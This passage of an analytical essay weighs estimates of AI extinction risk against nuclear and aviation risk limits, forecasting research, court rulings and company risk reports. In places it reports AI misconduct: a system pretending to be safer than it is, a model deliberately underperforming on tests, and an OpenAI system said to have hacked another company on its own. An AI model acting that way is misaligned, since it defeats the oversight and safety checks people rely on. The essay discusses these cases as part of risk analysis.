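That freedom depends on research being safer than operation, and scientists have given it up when they thought it might not be. In 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might escape and cause disease. According to AI Impacts, researchers observed the moratorium even though many disagreed with it. The next year, at the Asilomar conference in California, they agreed to let most of the work resume under strict guidelines. The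 committee's chairman, Paul Berg, later said that they had overestimated the risk, but that caution was sensible when they had no data. If a superintelligence could escape while its developers were still training or testing it, AI research would be more like those experiments than like designing a reactor on paper.

Existing limits reflect a judgment about benefits. The NRC compared nuclear power with coal, and NASA accepts a 1 in 270 risk because it wants people in space. If AI offers much greater benefits than electricity or space travel, its limit could reasonably be looser. Koessler and colleagues accept this in principle. They note that regulators often refuse to consider benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level, but can still consider them when setting that level.

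The maritime industry shows how hard it is to choose a risk limit. Its regulators divided airline revenue, as a proxy for aviation's economic benefit, by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. That method would work badly for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than it earns the company that made it.

Large benefits are a reason for a looser limit, but the number of people at risk is a reason for a stricter one. British limits are stricter for the public than for workers, and stricter still for nuclear accidents with many deaths. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires accidents that kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer, as Dutch planners traditionally did for chemical plants. Aviation is a partial exception, since its limit for catastrophic failures doesn't depend on the number of seats. No regulator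 seems to allow an accident to be more frequent because it would kill more people, so precedent doesn't support a looser limit for extinction than for a refinery explosion, unless the benefits are enormous.

### Risk limits designed for AI

Koessler and colleagues want AI to have its own risk limits. They think regulators should set them, because a company that imposes a risk on outsiders has neither the legitimacy nor the right incentives to decide how much is acceptable. But they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They therefore propose using the limits mainly to choose capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities require extra safeguards.

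The procedure starts with a limit on the risk of a particular harm. Analysts then build a risk model of the steps by which an AI system could cause that harm. The risk model helps them identify how capable a system would have to be to push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back under. The company can then mostly test for capabilities, which it can measure more reliably than risk.

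Suppose a regulator decided that no AI model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. (All the numbers here are invented.) Suppose analysts also estimated that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that a model able to correct laboratory mistakes would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The model would then add about 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times the limit. The ability to correct laboratory mistakes would become a capability threshold, and a company whose model crossed it would need safeguards that removed at least nine-tenths of the added risk.

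The limit could also affect a release directly. If the estimated risk exceeded it, the company might have to run further tests or inform its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to veto the release. Koessler and colleagues don't want the limit to determine automatically whether a release goes ahead, at least until the estimates improve. This makes their proposal closer to American practice for nuclear plants, where regulators use safety goals to help them write detailed rules, than to the Dutch ban on building homes where the risk is above one in a million.

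A company would have an incentive to produce low estimates, as NASA's managers did. One proposed remedy is to ask different experts about each step of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single person can easily adjust the final figure.

The limit would also need a time period and a baseline. Twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning, but a one-year limit would miss an attack by terrorists who needed several years to develop a weapon with a model's help. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that a model adds, which depends on what the company compares the model with. If the company may assume that competitors will soon release something just as dangerous, its model will seem to add almost no risk. Every company could make the same calculation and conclude that its model was safe to release,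 which is roughly the excuse Ford makes in Newport's imaginary example.

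## Whether the estimates are risk assessments

Engineers who tell a regulator that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years can show how they calculated that figure. Hubinger has published no calculation behind his 10%. Critics conclude that his estimate is a different kind of number and shouldn't be compared with a regulator's limit. The strength of their objection depends partly on how much engineers' estimates also rely on judgment.

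### An event tree for a reactor

Engineers call their method probabilistic risk assessment. They first choose the outcome they want to prevent, which at a nuclear plant is usually damage to the fuel. They then list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe. A typical question, according to the NRC, is how often a pipe of a given size can be expected to break. Engineers then draw an event tree for each initiating event. According to the NRC's *Event tree*, the tree branches on whether each safety system works or fails, and every path ends in either a safe recovery or core damage.

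Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency pumps should then replace the lost water, but they fail 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail, a backup tank should drain into the reactor, but it fails 1 time in 20. These numbers are invented. Over a million reactor-years, the 1,000 breaks would turn out as follows.

| After the pipe breaks | Times per million reactor-years | Result |
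|---|---|---|
| The pumps work | 990 | Safe recovery |
| The pumps fail and the tank works | 9.5 | Safe recovery |
| The pumps and the tank both fail | 0.5 | Core damage |

The frequency of core damage from this cause is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 2 million per reactor-year. A full assessment contains many such trees. Analysts also draw a fault tree for each safety system, which traces the system's failure back to particular parts. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage, as the NRC describes.

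Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. If a single electrical fault disabled both the pumps and the tank's valve in 1 of every 1,000 breaks, it would add one core damage accident per million reactor-years, tripling the total.

Each input is also uncertain. Suppose the estimated frequency of pipe breaks could be too high or too low by a factor of 10, the pumps' failure rate by a factor of 3, and the tank's by a factor of 5. Multiplying these factors gives 150, but the three errors probably won't all be in the same direction, so the usual statistical method gives a combined uncertainty of about a factor of 20. The result then ranges from 1 in 40 million to 1 in 100,000. Even the upper end is a tenth of the American benchmark for core damage, so a regulator could still use this rough estimate.

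### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to do something similar for AI is by Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seizing power from people. By existential catastrophe he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve extinction. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming in each case that the earlier ones had happened:

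1. People become able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, that make plans, and that understand how power would help them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
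4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

This has the form of an event tree, but nobody has counted how often any of these steps happens. Carlsmith gives reasons for his numbers instead. He stops at 65% on the fourth step partly because he expects smaller failures to give people warning. On the third step, he is unsure how often a system would succeed in pretending to be safer than it is. He describes the 5% as "highly-unstable" and subjective. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Few people could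 say confidently that their credence in such a claim was 40% and not 50%, yet adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%.

The steps are still useful because people who reject the total can see where they disagree. In 2023, a group of superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument. They thought each of the first three steps more likely than he did, but gave only 25% to the fourth, 5% to the fifth and 40% to the sixth. So they agreed that dangerous systems were likely but doubted that the danger would grow into a catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%, although their six figures multiply to 0.2%. The product of group averages need not match the group's overall estimate, but a fivefold difference between two ways of asking the same people is large.

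Carlsmith had to choose how to divide his argument into steps, whereas a reactor's pipes and pumps largely determine the branches of its event tree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides a closely related argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The choice can affect the final estimate because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the product.

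They may also forget that the steps are connected, like the pumps and tank that share an electrical fault. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had imagined six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, but a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was likely to survive the later ones too.

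Carlsmith knew of these problems and tested versions with fewer steps, which he adjusted to be consistent with the original. He also pointed out that multiplying the probabilities of his six premises gives a lower bound, since AI could seize power without all six being true. Nate Soares calls the 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

### Expert judgment in nuclear studies

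Nuclear engineers also rely on judgment. The method's first full application to commercial reactors was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which the physicist Norman Rasmussen directed for the American government. His team examined two plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They had records for many pumps and valves, but far less evidence about how operators would act in an emergency or how molten fuel would behave in a damaged reactor. For those questions, they often had to rely on experts' opinions.

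In 1978 a review group led by another physicist, Harold Lewis, approved of the method but found that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, when a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments. Although the study's estimate of the total risk was unreliable, it had rightly ranked small leaks and human error as more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

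Experience since then suggests that the total was too low. Worldwide, five cores have melted in about 20,000 reactor-years, which is five times the study's rate, although most of those reactors were of other designs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticized the NRC, argues that plant owners' later assessments were "overly optimistic" too, partly because they covered only the reactor core, not the used fuel stored in pools nearby. It also complained that the NRC required the calculations without setting minimum standards for them.

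These assessments still involve judgment. The NRC needed to know how often large cooling pipes at commercial American reactors would break, but none had ever broken in service, so it asked a panel of experts. Their estimates, published in 2008, are credences, like Carlsmith's.

Reactor risk estimates differ from Hubinger's mainly in how much evidence accompanies them. The panel could draw on decades of cracks and leaks in smaller pipes, and its answer was one input among hundreds, many of which engineers can check against records. Regulators also learn from near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* explains that the NRC uses the same trees to grade plant incidents, only one of which led to core damage in four decades. If one of two safety systems fails during an emergency, analysts can calculate how close the plant came to an accident. A reactor assessment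 also describes a particular plant with known equipment, whereas Hubinger's estimate is about machines whose design and safeguards are still undecided.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against using estimates of AI risk in policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the forecasts privately. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom should explain to them why, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways.

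One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. Car insurers do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that choosing a different group of drivers for comparison might change an estimate by 20%, a small enough difference for the estimate to be useful in setting premiums. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. These comparisons provide little evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

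A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has struck a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Such extrapolation works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The closest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind such estimates far shakier, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

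The remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment. In their view, this only excuses the forecaster from explaining the basis for that judgment, so the results are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor's division doesn't quite fit Carlsmith. He has no tested theory, but he explains his reasoning at each step, so a skeptic can dispute it. He can't, however, explain why the reasons for a step add up to 40% rather than 20% or 70%, and this is the hardest part of their case to answer.

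Data alone would not solve the problem either. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found that attacks became rarer in a regular way as the number of deaths rose. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the trend holds over a thousandfold range of deaths, and the extinction estimate extends it another ten-million-fold. If the trend bent slightly downward, the estimate would be 1,000 times smaller. AI has killed too few people for anyone to find even a trend like this, and any such trend would describe current systems, which aren't the ones that worry Hubinger.

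### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Even if the estimates can rest only on judgment, that judgment can be collected carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They went through four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another.

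They still disagreed widely. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and estimates varied even more within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, so even the middle half of their answers spanned a 48-fold range. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the graph.

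The groups disagreed about other dangers too. The organizers' summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives median estimates of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters for human extinction from any cause by 2100. So part of the gap over AI may come from how readily each group believes in general that humanity could die out.

The organizers also reported that few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and financial rewards for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that the forecasts mostly reflected participants' existing beliefs, since there was little evidence that could change them. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview. Stubbornness could also explain why so few changed their minds, but it would be surprising in the superforecasters as a group, since they built their reputations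 on updating in response to evidence.

The institute has since looked for evidence that could settle such disagreements sooner. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, tested on AI risk, in which experts propose shorter-term questions whose answers would be most informative about the long-term danger.

How organizers ask the question can matter more than whom they ask. In a companion survey, the median college graduate put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% when asked for a percentage. The organizers later told members of the same group that lightning has a 1-in-300,000 chance of killing a person, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one already has in mind. Percentages encourage answers above 1%, and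 odds make people think of lotteries. The public's answers are therefore almost worthless as measurements. Insiders nearly always state their estimates as percentages, and nobody seems to have asked them for odds.

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because specialists have often predicted worse than trained forecasters. But the tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared, and AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. The superforecasters underestimated its progress more. Both groups thought an AI was unlikely to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did. These errors weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, though they don't show that it was wrong.

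### What a track record can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record would not show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. People often trust forecasters with such a record even when they can't explain a prediction.

They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other reports it unless it is below 1%, in which case she says 1%. She therefore overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, she misreports only one forecast in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point.

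The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's habit of exaggerating worsens her average score by about 0.0000003, while luck changes individual scores by far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about 100 million. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from experience.

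That conclusion is too strong because it rests on the assumptions that the two forecasters answer different questions and that most of the questions are not about rare events. A purpose-built test would be much quicker. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, that would be strong evidence of exaggeration, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. However, someone who exaggerates the risk of coups and earthquakes might not exaggerate the risk from AI, or might do so by a different amount. The lack of comparable events therefore makes it hard to test people who forecast AI catastrophe, as well as to justify their forecasts.

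Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset, so anyone unsure of a risk has reason to choose a figure toward the top of their range. But a high estimate is not always a distortion, because a forecaster who is unsure of a risk should report the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million should report about 5%, even if that looks alarmist.

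### The critics of autumn 2026

Hubinger's post brought these objections to a much wider audience. Jake Gold (2026), a software engineer, wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume that it is an expert's estimate. He contrasted this with the Covid pandemic, when epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and tested biological mechanisms. Gold also remarked that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019, but youth is a weak objection, since Hinton is in his late seventies and gives the same number. Gold's main point applies to both men, because experience cannot make anyone an expert on an event that has never happened.

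In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She added that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Those predictions did all fail, but anyone alive to check them would see the same result, however great the danger had been.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) focuses on what the number is for. He recalls planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power through the 1980s and 1990s. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them much, because they had not considered that customers would want that power in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% would still not know what to prevent.

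Harford is more positive about the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who did the original research on superforecasters. The project uses AI systems to forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. It is promising because people can check the forecasts of small disasters against what happens, as nuclear regulators can with near misses. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

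If the second figure were exactly 5%, the risk averaged over everyone, including survivors, would be about 2 in 10,000 per person per year, twice the British ceiling for a member of the public. It would also match the 5% that human experts gave for rapid AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. This agreement is weak support for either number, because AI systems learn from what people write, which probably includes many human estimates.

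### Replies from forecasters

Molly Hickman, who helped run the 2022 tournament and later worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, has defended putting probabilities on unique events. She argues that people who refuse to give a number still make predictions, but they use words such as "negligible" that readers understand differently. In one test, NATO officers gave widely varying percentages for such phrases.

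Her main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the preceding weeks, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera published articles whose writers thought an invasion unlikely, while President Biden called it a "distinct possibility". Anyone following Metaculus could see the danger growing, as its users' combined estimate of the probability rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% two weeks before the invasion.

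This shows that probabilities can be useful for an event without close precedents. But the forecasters could study many earlier invasions and watch troops gather at the border, and everyone found out within weeks who was right. Extinction forecasts have none of these advantages. Hickman thinks the exact p(doom) figures matter less to policymakers than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe, so her position is closer to Harford's than it first seems.

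Numbers don't always make communication clearer, either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Their own limit for techno-optimism would be about a thousand times lower.

The most important reply is that an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Showing that Hubinger had no sound basis for 10% does not show that the risk is 1%, or that it isn't 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk is unknown, but they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase it, a claim they promised to argue for in a later essay. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it.

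Uncertainty can even raise the risk that a careful analyst reports. In the reactor example, the middle estimate was 1 in 2 million per year, uncertain by a factor of 20 either way. The average over that range is about 1 in 370,000, five times as high, because the few cases in which the plant is much more dangerous outweigh the many in which it is safer. Uncertainty can have this effect on small risks when it spans several orders of magnitude. It can't multiply an estimate like 25% by five, since the result would exceed 100%, and for estimates that high, more doubt is as likely to lower the average as to raise it.

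### Biases in both directions

Several biases push insiders' estimates upward. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then they work among colleagues who believe the same. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected for being concerned" and that he can't fully correct for their influence. If everyone else starts from one respected person's guess of 5%, a hundred similar estimates may contain little more information than the first.

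Modesty can also lead people to overestimate small risks. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He answers 5% because he doesn't want to seem overconfident. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

Warnings of extinction may also serve as marketing. Shendruk suspects that someone usually profits when insiders give them, because they make the insiders' products seem powerful and distract from the harm AI does now. The public AI Incident Database already lists more than 1,600 reported incidents, including frauds and a child hit by a self-driving car. The marketing motive fits a chief executive better than an employee who resigns before his shares vest, as Coxon did.

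Other biases push the estimates down. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and they avoid information that would frighten them. Those who think the danger is greatest may refuse to join an AI company or may leave one, so the remaining staff could be less worried than the whole group of people who have seen the evidence. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to play down the danger, because a high estimate invites regulation and lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor mention downward biases only in a footnote. They find these biases less persuasive, and they argue that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers first. But who bears the burden of proof doesn't affect the size of the downward biases.

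OpenAI has shown both incentives. Altman and Russell signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. When Musk sued Altman and OpenAI over the company's conversion to a for-profit and called Russell as an expert witness, OpenAI's lawyers asked the court to exclude him. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that they called his views "dystopian" and "alarmist".

Nobody knows whether the upward or the downward biases are stronger. Someone who believes that insiders exaggerate tenfold can divide Hubinger's figure by 10, but that factor is also a subjective estimate, supported by no better evidence than his figure is.

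### Russell's testimony and the judge's ruling

At a deposition in the lawsuit on December 2, 2025, a lawyer asked Russell whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk". According to PC Gamer, Russell replied "that's the right question" but gave no percentage of his own. He said people needed to be confident that the risk was no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He took the economist Daron Acemoglu's widely quoted figure of 25% to be a best guess based on what Acemoglu understood about the technology, safety research and likely regulation. When asked again, Russell said this was difficult partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

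OpenAI used this weakness at a hearing in March 2026. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell an estimate of 1 to 3% risk per year over ten years and said it had no scientific basis. Those rates compound to between 10% and 26% over the decade, almost exactly the range Amodei gave in 2023. This suggests that the figure was converted from industry leaders' estimates, not calculated separately. Musk's lawyers said they had cited the leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

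On March 25, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on what Russell could tell the jury. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed him to say that AI was powerful, that it carried substantial risks without further progress on controlling it, and that companies had strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She rejected OpenAI's argument that his opinions were irrelevant to the case, but she excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them.

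She gave two reasons, both about the probabilities of extinction that Russell had cited. First, Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own opinion, and an expert witness may not simply repeat what other people have said outside court. Second, she held that to the extent his opinion relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities", it was more likely to prejudice the jury unfairly than to inform it. The written ruling was therefore based mainly on how well the numbers were supported, not on their relevance. She did not find that the risk was low, or that no expert could ever estimate it.

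When Musk's lawyer raised the subject again on April 30, during the trial, the judge said it was not relevant to the case. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She accepted that there were risks and said that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. Russell testified in May without discussing extinction. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* reports that he told jurors about cybersecurity threats and about AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended.

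## Who has to show that the risk is low

The critics argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, because nobody has a sound one. Safety engineers tend to draw a different conclusion from the lack of a sound estimate, because in their industries it counts against whoever wants to run the plant. The operator of a reactor has to show that it is safe before a regulator will license it. According to the former refinery engineer who wrote MIRI's essay on reliability, mature industries don't begin an operation if they can't guarantee its safety with enough confidence.

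Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company whose product might kill a great many people must show in advance that the risk is acceptably low.
2. Superintelligence might kill a great many people.
3. No company can show that this risk is acceptably low, because nobody has a sound way to estimate it.
4. Therefore no company should build superintelligence yet.

Critics of p(doom) themselves claim that nobody can estimate the risk, so they can't easily reject that claim here. The argument holds even if Hubinger's 10% is wrong, as long as the danger is serious enough that a company should have to answer for it.

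American regulators licensed dozens of nuclear reactors before anyone could calculate the risk of one, which complicates the argument. A developer can sometimes demonstrate safety without calculating a probability, by showing that its plant can cope with specified accidents, but it has to know what could go wrong. AI companies are not close to knowing that about their systems. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organizations don't systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems.

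### The freedom to build

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on governments that want to restrict AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is partly about open models, which anybody can download and modify. A ban would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from these models, and a government would have to persuade them to make that sacrifice for a speculative danger.

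They also ask what readers would do if the two of them predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence. This shows a weakness in the argument against the companies, because if the possibility of disaster were enough to block a technology, anyone could block any technology by imagining a disaster. For example, an astronomer who wanted to send a radio signal into space could never prove that no hostile civilization would hear it.

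So there has to be some reason to suspect a risk before anyone is required to show that it is low. With AI, the people who build the technology are themselves raising the alarm, and some of their systems have already acted in ways nobody intended. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own in July. We can infer little from this about the probability of extinction, but it is more evidence than anyone has of a threat from aliens.

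A licensing rule would also avoid part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the government would have to justify requiring a license but wouldn't have to defend 10% or any other figure. The belief that superintelligence would be safe is also controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company acting on its beliefs is using its freedom, while a government acting on its own beliefs is taking freedom away. That answer is good when the company risks mainly its own money, but weak when the company's choice could kill people who had no part in it.

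The United States has used both rules. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and since 1938 drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. But under a 1976 law on industrial chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a substance already on the market posed an unreasonable risk. Doctors had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer, and the agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but in 1991 a court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not justified it well enough. The drug rule also leads to deaths, because some patients die waiting for medicines that turn out to work.

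### A technology with no record

Suppose a company has engineered a plastic-eating microbe and wants to release it into the ocean. Nobody has released anything like it, and biologists have no agreed model of how it would spread. Some guess it has a one in ten chance of ruining fisheries that millions of people depend on. Others put the chance at one in a million, and neither group can show that the other is wrong.

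If the regulator has to justify a restriction, it fails to do so, and the company releases the microbe. Everyone then learns from the result who was right, but if the pessimists were right, nobody can recall the microbe.

If the company has to show that the microbe is safe, it fails as well, and the plastic stays in the ocean. That may be a serious mistake, but the company can correct it by returning next year with results from sealed tanks. It also has a reason to run those experiments, which it wouldn't have if missing evidence counted in its favor.

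Putting the burden of proof on the company works better here because the harm would be permanent and the delay would be temporary. If the microbe could survive for only a week, releasing a little of it would be a sensible experiment. If people were dying for lack of it, delay would also do permanent harm, as Bostrom argues about disease and aging.

The burden of proof also becomes unreasonable if no evidence could meet it. A test tank never fully matches an ocean, so a regulator who demanded certainty would in effect ban the microbe forever. AI has the same problem, because tests on today's models may reveal little about a superintelligence. A fair rule would have to state in advance what evidence would be enough.

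### Anthropic's risk reports

Some companies have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They considered one danger, that a model with its own aims would act in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

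Anthropic's first full Risk Report followed in February 2026. Anthropic limited it to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" from its own systems and took its existing safeguards into account. A second report came out in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarizes that report's four ratings.

| Danger | Rating in August 2026 | Change |
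|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low | Up from "very low" in February |
| AI that automates research and development | Low | Less confidence than before |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | No higher than low | Worse than Anthropic had thought |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low | Still very uncertain |

Hacking has no rating, although the commentary describes it as the main reason for the changes in the report.

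Anthropic's argument about misaligned models is structured somewhat like an engineer's event tree. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks it into separate claims. One is that the misbehavior seen so far is worrying but not catastrophic. Another, supported by four further claims, is that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. An engineer would give each branch a frequency, but Anthropic uses phrases such as "very unlikely". The post also notes that a model that deliberately does badly on tests would be hard to catch.

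Outsiders have checked some of this work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to unpublished Anthropic material. The section rated the risk of catastrophe as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. This gap in the argument doesn't show that the risk was high. But a nuclear regulator could refuse a license over such a gap, while METR can only publish its opinion.

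The August report also revealed that a safeguard had failed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, which about 50,000 people could access. Anthropic therefore published its February ratings without knowing that part of its protection was off. A reactor analyst who made such a discovery would change one failure rate and recalculate the total risk, but it is hard to tell how much the discovery should affect a rating expressed in words.

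Anthropic doesn't seem to have said what probability "low" stands for. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes recommendations for keeping those risks "reliably low" across the industry, which raises the same question. A regulator could set a limit in words, such as going ahead only if the risk is low, but Koessler and colleagues find this is very uncommon.

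### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company wrote that this documentation would ideally be a safety case, the structured argument from evidence that other dangerous industries use. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

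In November the company described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They cover three stages of a model's life:

- During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment without live internet access.
- Before staff use the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended, and then monitors it closely.
- Once the public can use the model, OpenAI tries to prevent both misuse and misbehavior on a large scale.

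A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI also says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure measures how quickly the company can react to trouble, not how likely trouble is.

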